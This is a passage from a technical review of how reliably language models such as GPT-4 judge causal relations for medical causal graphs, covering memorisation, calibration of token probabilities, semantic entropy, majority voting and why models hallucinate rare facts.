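| Alarm | 46 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 76.8 | 118.7 | 119.8 | 97.8 |

The model did worse with less information, which Zhang and colleagues read as strong evidence that it reasons instead of retrieving memorised graphs. But descriptions can help a model recall a graph as well as reason about it, so the worse results don't show that it was reasoning. The results also vary more than their conclusion suggests. The model recovered Asia exactly from the names alone, as one would expect if it had memorised the graph. On Alarm, removing the descriptions increased the distance by only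 2.0.

The model had little success on Alarm and Hailfinder. With full information, its Alarm graph was only slightly closer to the reference than an empty graph would be, and its Hailfinder graph was farther from the reference than an empty one. These results rule out complete recall of the two graphs, but they can't show that the model reasoned well about them.

A better test would change the question so that recall and reasoning give different answers. For example, if the prompt defined "age" as a biological age based partly on HbA1c, a model that repeated the usual fact that HbA1c does not affect age would be wrong. Feng and colleagues used similar scenarios, and the models often changed their answers.

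### What the closed screening dataset rules out

Takayama and colleagues turned to unpublished screening records because their results on public data couldn't exclude recall. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has published the records or the analysis of them, so GPT-4's training data contained neither.
2. GPT-4 therefore can't have answered by reproducing them.
3. Its answers still brought the causal graph closer to accepted medical knowledge.
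4. GPT-4 can therefore improve a graph for a dataset that it hasn't memorised.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion matters to anyone with private health records. The third step is the weakest. It rests on one subsample, which was chosen because the algorithms had failed on it, and the clearest improvement was removing arrows into age.

But the argument doesn't show that GPT-4 inferred anything. Takayama and colleagues say earlier research left open whether models perform genuine causal inference or merely reproduce memorised datasets. GPT-4 could also have recalled a textbook fact, and using unpublished records doesn't rule that out. The records contain the same variables as many published studies, so a model that had read that HbA1c rises with age could confidently answer "yes" without combining any facts.

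This is especially clear for the question-only prompt, because GPT-4 answered it without seeing any results, so publishing the raw numbers would hardly have changed its answers. The secrecy rules out a published graph of these particular records, but GPT-4 could still have read about a similar one, such as the one in Kotoku and colleagues' 2020 causal analysis of health checkups in Osaka.

A hospital that wants a sensible graph may not need to know whether GPT-4 recalled or inferred the effect of age on HbA1c, but the difference matters when the same model judges a pair of variables that medical texts rarely discuss. The closed dataset provides no evidence about such pairs, because nobody has sorted its 42 questions by whether medical texts answer them.

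### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) makes the best-known case against treating correct answers as proof of causal reasoning. It conjectures that a language model may only be repeating causal knowledge from its training text. People write down causal facts, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", and a model trained to predict text learns to reproduce these sentences. It can therefore answer a causal question correctly even if it cannot work out what causes what.

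Feng and colleagues' results support part of this. The models they tested did better on relations that appeared more often in the training text, and inserting false statements made them less confident in true ones. But these were small models from 2024 or earlier, and a link with frequency doesn't mean that recall explains every correct answer. KaPatel and colleagues' method scored between 0.42 and 0.82 on graphs of particular computer systems, which included relations such as how the number of running processes affects memory use. The training text probably didn't state most of those relations in that form. GPT-5.2 probably applied general knowledge about computers, which is more than recall, although the statistical tests also contributed.

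Srivastava and colleagues reply that recall is useful even if the conjecture is true. They argue that most scientific studies mix known and new variables, so a model saves the scientist time by supplying the known relations. This is a good reason to use a model for screening data, where medical research has covered many of the pairs of variables and a human expert would mostly be recalling facts too.

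The reply holds only for known facts that apply to the people in the dataset. A researcher can check these against the literature, so the model saves work but adds no new evidence. If nobody has studied a pair of variables, a model that only recalls facts has nothing to draw on, but it may still answer "yes" or "no".

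## Predictive uncertainty and what the model's confidence measures

GPT-4 answers "yes" or "no" about every pair of variables, including pairs that medical research has barely studied, so researchers need a way to tell which answers to trust. Takayama and colleagues use the probability of "yes", which they interpret as GPT-4's confidence that the effect exists. They require an arrow in the causal graph when this probability is high enough and forbid it when it is low enough. This works only if the probability reflects predictive uncertainty, meaning how much the answer could vary for the same question. Answers with extreme probabilities must also be right nearly all the time, because a model with no predictive uncertainty can still give the same wrong answer every time.

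### One explanation out of many

Because the software draws each token at random, the same prompt can produce many different explanations of an effect, and each can lead to a different probability of "yes". The overall probability that GPT-4 will answer "yes" is an average over all of them. In the formula that Takayama and colleagues give, slightly rewritten here, Q is the prompt, w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of one explanation, and the sum covers every explanation the model could write:

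P(yes | Q) = Σ P(w₁ | Q) × P(w₂ | Q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | Q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) × P(yes | Q, w₁, …, wₙ)

The last factor is the probability of "yes" after a particular explanation. The factors before it multiply to the probability that the model writes that explanation. In this invented example there are only three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Chance that the model writes it | Probability of "yes" after it | Product |
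|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supports the effect | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.490 |
| Supports it with reservations | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| Dwells on the doubts | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

The products add up to 0.678, so the arrow should stay unknown. But the procedure samples only one explanation. Half the time it would get 0.98 and force the arrow, and a fifth of the time it would get 0.04 and forbid it.

The five readings don't help, because they all follow the same explanation. If that explanation focuses on the doubts, every reading will be close to 0.04. Repeating the reading only averages out small fluctuations in the probabilities that OpenAI's service returns for an identical prompt.

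Takayama and colleagues estimated the size of these fluctuations from 1,650 judgements. The standard error of the five-reading mean is about 0.013 near the thresholds, so they consider the true value almost certain to be below 0.05 when the mean is 0.04 or less, and above 0.05 when the mean is 0.08 or more. They conclude that their way of filling in the matrix is statistically valid for common-sense questions. However, they acknowledge that they held the explanation fixed, so the analysis covers only the noise in the final step and doesn't test whether the answers are medically correct.

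### A coefficient of 1.25 or 1.30

A different explanation can change the result by much more than 0.013. In the case described earlier, Takayama and colleagues changed the coefficient in the prompt from 1.25 to 1.30. The mean probability that age affects HbA1c rose from 0.0493 to 0.9833, and a true arrow went from forbidden to forced.

The two explanations have similar medical content. The one for 1.25 lists five ways in which ageing can raise blood sugar, including lower insulin sensitivity and a weaker pancreas. It also includes the caveats that the size of the effect is hard to judge without the original units and that long-term studies should confirm the effect. The explanation for 1.30 covers the biological mechanism, earlier research, the size of the effect, possible confounders and the age range of the sample. It too includes reservations, and it notes that the effect seems large.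 Takayama and colleagues found the explanation for 1.30 more assertive about causation.

Since only one number in the prompt changed, they attribute the jump mainly to randomness in text generation. This is probably right, but they report only one explanation for each coefficient, so they can't separate chance from any effect of the number. Generating twenty explanations with the coefficient at 1.25 would have shown how much the probability varies by chance.

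The two probabilities average about 0.52, which would have marked the arrow as unknown and left the decision to the data. The lower probability is only 0.0007 below the threshold and has a standard error of 0.013, so another five readings after the same explanation would have a nearly even chance of averaging above the threshold.

A researcher can estimate the sum over possible explanations by sampling several from the model, reading the probability of "yes" after each, and taking the mean. This works because the model writes each explanation as often as its probability implies. Takayama and colleagues object that nobody has worked out how to measure the probability of every possible explanation, but the estimate doesn't require those probabilities.

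The closer the average is to a threshold, the more explanations are needed. Suppose each explanation leads to a probability of either 0 or 1. If 5% of them lead to "no", the chance that n explanations all lead to "yes" is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A researcher who wants to be reasonably sure that the average is above 0.95 would therefore need 59 explanations that all lead to "yes". For the 42 screening questions, that means 2,478 explanations instead of 42. A handful per question would still expose many of the unstable answers.

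Takayama and colleagues also considered having GPT-4 write the explanation and the verdict as one text, but the verdict would still depend on the words before it. They suggest making the explanations more uniform, for example by giving GPT-4 a fixed list of points to cover, coefficients in their original units, or examples of good answers. This could make the probability steadier without making it more accurate. If the list led every explanation to focus on doubts, the probability would be low every time.

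### Two simulations with altered statistics

The two coefficients come from a larger experiment on how far statistics in the prompt can influence GPT-4. Takayama and colleagues took a DirectLiNGAM result, changed the numbers for one arrow, and presented it to GPT-4 as a real result. They did this in three ways:

- They gave a coefficient for each arrow, and varied the one for the chosen arrow from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05.
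- They gave bootstrap probabilities instead, and varied the chosen one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- They gave both numbers, and varied the coefficient from −1 to 1 and the bootstrap probability from 0.1 to 1, both in steps of 0.1.

Each arrow has 302 settings. The researchers reasoned that GPT-4's knowledge is firm if the probability of "yes" stays near 0 or 1 in all of them.

Simulation A tested three impossible arrows, from BMI, waist circumference and HbA1c into age. In every setting with a single number, the probability of "yes" stayed below 0.00001, even when the prompt stated that the algorithm had found the arrow in every resample. GPT-4 wrote a separate explanation for each setting, 276 in total for these tests, and none led to "yes". Sampling many explanations would have changed nothing here. But age depends only on a person's date of birth, so these are among the easiest causal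 questions in the dataset.

Simulation B tested the effects of age on BMI, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and HbA1c, all four of which doctors accept. It started from the graph for all 123,151 records, which contains all four arrows. This time the probability of "yes" varied widely. Takayama and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results, and the table gives the fitted probability at each end of the range.

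| Effect | Only the coefficient shown, from −2 to 2 | Only the bootstrap probability shown, from 0 to 1 | Both shown, bootstrap probability from 0.1 to 1, coefficient at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age → BMI | 0.76 to 0.56 | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.66 |
| Age → SBP | 0.92 to 0.70 | 0.78 to −0.03 | 0.81 to 0.80 |
| Age → DBP | 0.86 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.17 | 0.41 to 0.81 |
| Age → HbA1c | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.47 to 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.71 |

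The strangest result is for systolic pressure, where GPT-4's fitted support for the effect fell from 0.78 to about zero as the bootstrap probability rose from 0 to 1, meaning that the algorithm found the arrow more consistently. (The line ends slightly below zero because a straight line only roughly fits probabilities.) Support for the effect on diastolic pressure also fell. Takayama and colleagues report both declines as statistically significant but don't know why they occurred. Each line is fitted to only eleven explanations, so a few unusual ones could have tilted it.

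When the prompt included both numbers, a higher bootstrap probability increased support for three of the effects and barely changed it for the fourth. Each of these lines is based on 210 settings, so they are more reliable. GPT-4 can evidently respond to a bootstrap probability in the sensible direction, but not with every prompt.

The lines for the coefficient are harder to interpret. GPT-4 had to say whether age has any effect, and coefficients of −2 and 2 would both indicate a strong one. A consistent judge would give its lowest probability when the coefficient is near zero, which a straight line can't represent. For HbA1c, the probability often approached 1 when the coefficient was positive and rarely did when it was negative. HbA1c rises with age, so GPT-4 may have been partly judging whether the algorithm's result was believable. The prompt for the explanation includes the question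 of whether the statistical result is plausible, so the verdict may mix that question with whether the effect exists.

### When the data influence the judgement meant to correct them

With the statistical prompts, the same data affect the final graph twice, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an expert who hasn't seen the data thinks an arrow is as likely as not, and the data favour it by four to one. Combining the two gives odds of four to one, or a probability of 0.80. If the expert has already taken the data into account and the algorithm then uses the same data again, the odds become sixteen to one, or a probability of 0.94, which is close to the threshold for forcing the arrow.

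When prior knowledge about an arrow is weak, the procedure can leave the arrow unknown, and the algorithm then uses the data once, by a known rule. There is a reasonable argument for also showing GPT-4 the statistics, since evidence should matter most in these cases. The two simulations roughly fit that pattern, because GPT-4's answers did not change with the numbers for impossible arrows but did for less obvious ones. However, those changes were erratic, and could turn an arrow that should have stayed unknown into a hard constraint.

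Takayama and colleagues recognise this risk and advise researchers to run similar simulations before using the method, especially for effects that the graph must include. These simulations can show which judgements change with the statistics, but a judgement that never changes may still be wrong.

### Calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 95% of the causal judgements to which a calibrated model assigns 0.95 are correct. The probability that a language model assigns to the answer "yes" need not match this frequency.

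The screening dataset is too small to test calibration. The question-only prompt produced 14 forced entries before loops were repaired, and nobody has established whether most of them are correct. Even if all 14 were correct, the true error rate at that level of model confidence could be as high as 19%, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05.

*CauTion* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's reliability without an answer key. The method treats an arrow as correct when several causal discovery algorithms agree on it, then measures how often the model agrees with them. This takes little work, but the algorithms can all make the same error. In the screening subsample, all three missed the arrow from age to HbA1c, so agreement among them doesn't prove that an arrow is absent. The arrows they agree on may also be easier than the ones a researcher needs help with.

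### Twelve models on six published graphs

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, using six published graphs with known answers and 12 models with downloadable weights. Seven of the models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and five have 31 to 72 billion. For every ordered pair of variables, each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and state its confidence from 0 to 100%. The test took about 2.5 million queries.

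The study used five prompts. One gave only the variable names and a description of the subject, and another added definitions. The other three added a request for reasoning, five worked examples, or both. The table gives the average results for the five larger models.

| Graph | Subject | Variables | Share of ordered pairs with an arrow | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | Lung disease | 7 | 19% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
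| River Status | Ecology | 15 | 12% | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| COVID | Risks and benefits of a vaccine | 20 | 7% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Coal Gasifier | Industrial accidents | 39 | 2.6% | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Hepar2 | Liver disease | 70 | 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Munin1 | Nerve and muscle tests | 186 | 0.8% | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The models output "yes" far too often. On the liver graph, only about one in twelve of their "yes" answers matched an arrow in the reference graph, and they still missed two fifths of the arrows in it. Recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. The good result on AsiaM may be partly due to memorisation, because five models could list most of its variables from a short description. None of the 12 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so these error rates can't be applied directly to current leading models.

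Kumar and colleagues then examined which kinds of pairs the models got wrong. They took each question of whether A causes B where the reference has no arrow from A to B, and checked whether the reference has an arrow from B to A, an indirect path from A to B, or neither.

| Relation in the reference graph | Queries | Wrongly affirmed | Share of these errors with stated confidence of at least 80% |
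|---|---|---|---|
| B directly causes A | 29,559 | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| A causes B only indirectly | 161,520 | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Neither | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 78.4% |

They conclude that models often recognise that two variables are causally related but get the direction wrong or mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. Munin1 supplies 83% of the queries, so it dominates these totals. But the error rate was higher for indirect relations than for unrelated pairs on all six graphs, and higher for reversed relations than for unrelated pairs on five. Unrelated pairs still account for about nine in ten errors because they are so common.

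The 40.0% for indirect relations probably overstates the models' mistakes. All five prompts asked "does A cause B?", and "yes" is a fair answer if A causes B through another variable. The word "directly" appeared in three of the prompts, in the request for a confidence score, but not in the instructions of the two reasoning prompts. A "yes" for an indirect relation can still put a wrong arrow in the graph, but it isn't necessarily a mistake about whether A causes B. The 36.0% for reversed relations doesn't have this problem, because if a loop-free graph has an arrow from B to A, A can't affect B by any route. Some of the affirmed arrows may also be plausible effects that the makers of the reference graph left out.

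A follow-up test did ask explicitly about direct effects, making four of the models choose between A → B, B → A and no direct arrow on four of the graphs. GPT-4 had affirmed both BMI → waist and waist → BMI, which this format makes impossible. F1 rose for three of the four models, but only Gemma 4 31B produced graphs closer to the references on average. Llama 3.3 70B found 80% of the true arrows, up from 8%, but added so many false ones that its graphs became much worse. On Munin1, it drew an arrow for 91% of the unconnected pairs and found none of the true arrows that pointed from the second variable named to the first, so the order of the names in the prompt probably affected its answers.

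### Four measures of confidence

Kumar and colleagues compared four ways to measure how confident a model is:

- the percentage that the model states
- the token probability of its "yes" or "no", which is the closest to what Takayama and colleagues use
- the share of the five prompts that produce the majority answer
- the share of models in the same size group that give the majority answer

They scored each measure in several ways. For calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, squared the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the squares. If average confidence in a group is 90% and 60% of the answers are right, the gap is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly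 chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random.

| Measure | Calibration error, smaller models | Calibration error, larger models | AUROC, smaller models | AUROC, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.229 | 0.205 | 0.358 | 0.448 |
| Token probability | 0.226 | 0.217 | 0.611 | 0.582 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.661 | 0.772 |
| Agreement across models | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.692 | 0.704 |

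A squared error of 0.2 corresponds to a typical gap of about 45 percentage points, so stated confidence and token probability were both badly calibrated. Calibration is different from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't help identify the wrong answers.

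Agreement did better on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none could have been with only six graphs. The smallest p-value the test can produce from six pairs of results is 2/2⁶, or 0.031, which the correction raises to 0.1875. Both forms of agreement had a lower calibration error than stated confidence and token probability on all six graphs, for both smaller and larger models. The evidence for agreement is therefore stronger than the lack of significance suggests, although six graphs is still a small sample.

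The wording of the prompts may have made stated confidence look worse than it is. In three prompts, the model had to state its confidence "that A directly causes B". A model that gave an effect a 5% probability could reasonably answer "No, 5%", which the analysis would count as very low confidence in a correct answer. That could explain why the AUROC is below 0.5. This wording doesn't affect the overconfident errors in the previous table, because all of those answers were "yes". But all five worked examples state a confidence between 88% and 98%, and models may have copied such numbers. High-confidence errors were most common with the prompt that combined examples and reasoning (55.2% of questions about indirect relations) and least common with the name-only prompt (13.6%).

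Adding a request for reasoning to the definitions increased the rate of high-confidence errors on reversed relations from 21.8% to 30.3%. But the template put the answer before the reasoning, so many models may have answered first and justified it afterwards. These results therefore don't settle whether Takayama and colleagues were right to have GPT-4 write an explanation first.

The token probabilities also may not describe the model's written answers. For Qwen2.5 72B on the liver graph with the reasoning prompt, they had a calibration error of 0.950 and an AUROC of 0.500. A model that answered "yes" to every pair with complete confidence would get exactly these scores, since it would be right 2.5% of the time and the gap between its confidence and accuracy, squared, would be 0.975², or 0.95. But Qwen's written answers missed about 41% of the true arrows, so it can't have answered "yes"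 to everything, and the recorded probabilities evidently didn't describe those answers. Token probabilities can be informative when a model answers at once. With the name-only prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.87 on five of the six graphs. GPT-4 also answers at once in the final step of Takayama and colleagues' procedure, but they didn't test its calibration.

Recalculating the token probabilities at a higher temperature made Gemma 4 31B less overconfident but hardly changed Qwen2.5 72B. This adjustment moves all probabilities towards 0.5 without changing which answer is more likely, so it can keep a wrong answer from crossing a threshold but can't correct the answer.

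Agreement also has a weakness as a guide for forcing arrows. On average across the six graphs, 93% of ordered pairs have no arrow, so a unanimous "no" is likely to be right even without any domain knowledge. The case for forcing an arrow depends on how often an agreed "yes" is right. For the larger models, Kumar and colleagues kept only the arrows supported by at least four of the five prompts. This removed 45% of the arrows and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, so two thirds of the remaining arrows were still absent from the reference graphs.

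### Stable answers that are wrong

Rewording or resampling a question can reveal only the errors that vary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a "semantic illusion" as a wrong answer that becomes right under at least one rewording that adds no information. A "confabulation" stays wrong, with no sign of uncertainty, under every rewording and every reasonable setting, so these methods cannot expose it.

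The same limit applies to semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it in three steps, following a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues:

1. Draw five answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if a second language model finds that each implies the other.
3. Calculate −Σ p ln(p), where p is the share of answers in each group.

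If three answers say that age affects diastolic pressure and two say that it doesn't, the entropy of the answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. If all five answers agree, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

*The Confidence Manifold* tested whether entropy separates correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and entropy's AUROC was only 0.58. Models learn popular misconceptions from training text and repeat them consistently, so their wrong answers often have low entropy. The same could happen with a mistaken causal claim that many medical texts repeat.

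The measured uncertainty also depends on which text the researcher compares. The explanations for coefficients of 1.25 and 1.30 both concluded that an effect of age on HbA1c was plausible, so a researcher who compared these conclusions might group them together and find no uncertainty. Comparing the final verdicts would reveal the uncertainty, because GPT-4 would almost always answer "no" after one explanation and "yes" after the other. Semantic entropy can still help reduce the influence of unstable judgements. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses it to move such judgements towards a low baseline probability.

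Combining several models or prompts can correct errors only if they don't all make the same ones. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) states the usual assumption that each model is wrong less than half the time and that the models' errors are roughly independent. If five models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If they all learned the same misconception from the same medical texts, the majority is wrong as often as any single model, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

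GPT-4's answers on the screening subsample show how this can happen with prompts. If a researcher had counted each probability above 0.5 as "yes" and taken the majority across Takayama and colleagues' five prompts, the result would have been "no" for all four accepted effects of age. The vote would have been four to one against an effect on BMI and diastolic pressure, and three to two against an effect on systolic pressure and HbA1c. Four of the five prompts contained results from the same faulty first run, so the answers were not independent.

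## Why the risk grows in specialised medicine

Medical texts discuss BMI and blood pressure constantly, so a language model has had many chances to learn how the two are related. It has had far fewer chances to learn what causes neurological injury in children on life support. The argument that hallucination is a greater risk in specialised medicine has five premises:

1. Medical texts state specialised relations less often.
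2. Models recall rarely stated facts less reliably.
3. Specialised datasets contain codes and local definitions that a model can misread.
4. Specialists disagree about many of the relations, so there is often no settled answer to check against.
5. The people who use the model are less able to notice its mistakes.

### A common problem and a rare one

In *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested six models in two fields. One dataset covers 3,856 first-time mothers and includes nine risk factors, such as age, BMI and smoking, and four complications, such as gestational diabetes and preterm birth. The other dataset covers 71 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. This dataset includes seven possible causes of neurological injury, such as low blood pressure and a low platelet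 count.

Google Scholar returned about 80 times as many results for the pregnancy topic (2.7 million) as for the life-support topic (34,000). This only loosely supports the first premise, because a search result may not contain a causal statement. The relevant count for a causal graph is the number of texts that discuss each pair of variables, which Mathur and colleagues didn't measure.

Clinical experts drew a reference graph for each field. For every ordered pair of variables, the researchers asked each model five times whether there was a causal edge, and included definitions of both variables in the prompt. They then added the edges in order of how often the model had affirmed them, leaving out any that would complete a loop. The table is calculated from their published counts.

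| Model | Life support: arrows drawn | Absent from reference | Pregnancy: arrows drawn | Absent from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 1 (25%) | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 7 (58%) | 27 | 10 (37%) |
| Gemini | 22 | 18 (82%) | 40 | 21 (53%) |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 (67%) | 36 | 15 (42%) |
| Llama | 26 | 23 (88%) | 63 | 41 (65%) |
| OpenBioLLM | 26 | 22 (85%) | 60 | 38 (63%) |
| All six | 99 | 77 (78%) | 243 | 131 (54%) |

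Five of the six models had a larger share of wrong arrows in the rare field, life support, than in pregnancy. Random guessing would also produce some of this gap, because the life-support reference has only about 8 of its 56 possible arrows and the pregnancy reference has about 31 of 156. Random arrows would be right 14% of the time for life support and 20% for pregnancy. The models' arrows were right 22% and 46% of the time, so they did better than chance in both fields, but by a smaller factor in life support.

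Their answers also contradicted each other more often on life support. The researchers had to delete 34% of the affirmed life-support arrows to break loops, compared with 23% in pregnancy. Gemini lost 13 of 35 arrows for life support and none of 40 for pregnancy. But these are only two fields, and they differ in more than the amount of literature, so the comparison can't show that scarce literature caused the extra errors.

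All six models came closer to both references when the researchers listed all the variables and asked for the whole graph at once. Gemini's structural Hamming distance fell from 21 to 9 in life support and from 32 to 16 in pregnancy. A model given every variable can identify when an effect runs through a third variable, which is harder with Takayama and colleagues' pairwise questions.

A large literature may also make wrong arrows harder to detect. Mathur and colleagues first ruled out arrows that ran backwards in time, then used the data to delete others from the whole-graph answers. The second step removed 62% of the wrong arrows in life support but only 19% in pregnancy. They suggest that the models' wrong arrows in life support, the rarer field, often joined uncorrelated variables, which made them easy to detect from the data. In pregnancy, the models could draw on studies of many populations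 and on public discussion of mixed quality, and some of those claims may not apply to first-time mothers without diabetes.

If this is right, wrong arrows are less common in a well-documented field but harder to remove. However, the sample sizes could also explain the result. With only 71 children, an arrow stays in the graph only if the association is strong, so the procedure would delete many arrows, right or wrong.

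### Recognising a causal statement

A large literature is of little use to a model that can't tell causal statements from other text. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models with downloadable weights could detect if a passage stated a causal relation, and then extract the words for the cause and the effect. This differs from judging a pair of variables from memory, because the answer is in the prompt.

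The best average scores were 49.57% for detection and 47.12% for extraction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the best at detection, scored 66.00% on single sentences without causal wording, such as "Smoking damages the lungs", but only 47.66% on those with causal wording. The latter included decoys such as "The cause of the rash is unknown", so the model may have relied too much on words like "cause".

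These scores are weak evidence about medicine, because the 12 datasets also cover news, finance and general knowledge. They may also understate what the models could recognise. Some models scored between 1% and 4% on detection, far below random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task, which suggests that many replies were unusable and not simply wrong. The annotators also counted "Scientists believe X causes Y" as non-causal because it reports a claim, which a careful reader might dispute.

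### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why rarity should matter for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can know it only from having read it.
2. Some birthdays appear many times in the training text, some once and some never. The share of birthday statements whose fact appears exactly once estimates the chance that a new statement would be about a birthday the text never mentions. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
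3. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in real text. It therefore also gives some probability to statements about birthdays it has never read.
4. Each of those birthdays has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all such statements are false.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

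error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, 2/E is 2/364, or about 0.005, so this term hardly matters.

A yes-or-no question, however, has only one wrong answer, so 2/E is 2 and the right-hand side is always negative. Since an error rate can't be below zero, the formula guarantees nothing here, and it can't show that a model will give wrong verdicts about rare causal relations. It is more relevant to the explanation that GPT-4 writes before its verdict in Takayama and colleagues' procedure, because an effect size or a trial's name has very many wrong alternatives.

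Another result from Kalai and colleagues does cover questions with two options. The error rate is at least the lowest rate at which any model of the same type could confuse valid answers with errors. This minimum depends on how well that type of model can represent the distinction, not directly on how often a fact appears.

Unlike birthdays, causal relations in medicine can sometimes be inferred from other knowledge. A model that has learned how the kidneys regulate fluid may correctly infer an effect that no text states. More direct evidence on yes-or-no causal judgements comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that models did better on relations that appeared more often in their training text.

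Other theoretical work limits the result further. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the result, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out. The bound also weakens for a poorly calibrated model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) notes that perfect calibration on rare facts could force a model to give probability to false statements it has never seen.

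### Why models guess

Later stages of training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to choose models that guess.

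They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Takayama and colleagues' threshold of 0.95 for forcing an arrow corresponds to a penalty of 19 if the probability of "yes" is calibrated. But their prompt mentions no penalty and offers no way to abstain.

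Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. The percentages below are calculated from their average scores and may be off by a percentage point.

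| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The first three models answered almost every question and got between 28% and 47% of them wrong. The check removed about two thirds of their wrong answers and a third of Claude's, but it also removed some right answers from every model, which would lower all four models' scores on an ordinary leaderboard. The questions aren't medical, and newer models have since been released, so these percentages aren't estimates of current error rates on causal judgements.

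Abstaining does little harm in a causal graph, because the arrow stays unknown and can be determined from the data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But the prompt has to allow abstention. Mathur and colleagues' prompt for single pairs told the model to answer "No" when the answer was unknown. In a prior knowledge matrix, such a "No" would forbid an arrow merely because the answer was unknown.

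### Codes and local definitions

In the pregnancy dataset, a variable labelled METS records physical activity in metabolic equivalents. Doctors also use "MetS" for metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions including high blood pressure and excess weight around the waist. A model that saw only the label could confuse the two. It might still agree with the reference arrow from METS to high blood pressure, but its explanation would be wrong, and the same mistake could lead it to a false answer about another pair of variables.

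Other variables have definitions that no textbook would contain. In the life-support data, RelativepCO2 is the change in blood carbon dioxide from before the machine was connected to 24 hours after. High lactate counts only if it occurred in the first 24 hours, and doctors confirmed neurological injury only after the treatment ended. This timing limits which way an arrow in the causal graph can point. A screening visit measures everything at about the same time, so its data don't limit the arrows in this way.

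Long, Schuster and Piché (2023) noted in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?* that language models are sensitive to the choice of words and context. KaPatel and colleagues' method likewise did much worse when the variables had only labels such as X1. Researchers can prevent many misreadings by defining every variable in the prompt, so these misreadings come partly from careless prompts rather than from medicine.

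But definitions can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Kumar and colleagues tested prompts with and without definitions. Their models scored much lower on the large medical graphs than on the small one. On Munin1, the graph about nerve and muscle tests, definitions raised one model's recall from 0.26 to 0.52 but lowered its precision from 0.032 to 0.020. The model found twice as many true arrows, but it affirmed more than three times as many arrows in total.

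### Where specialists disagree

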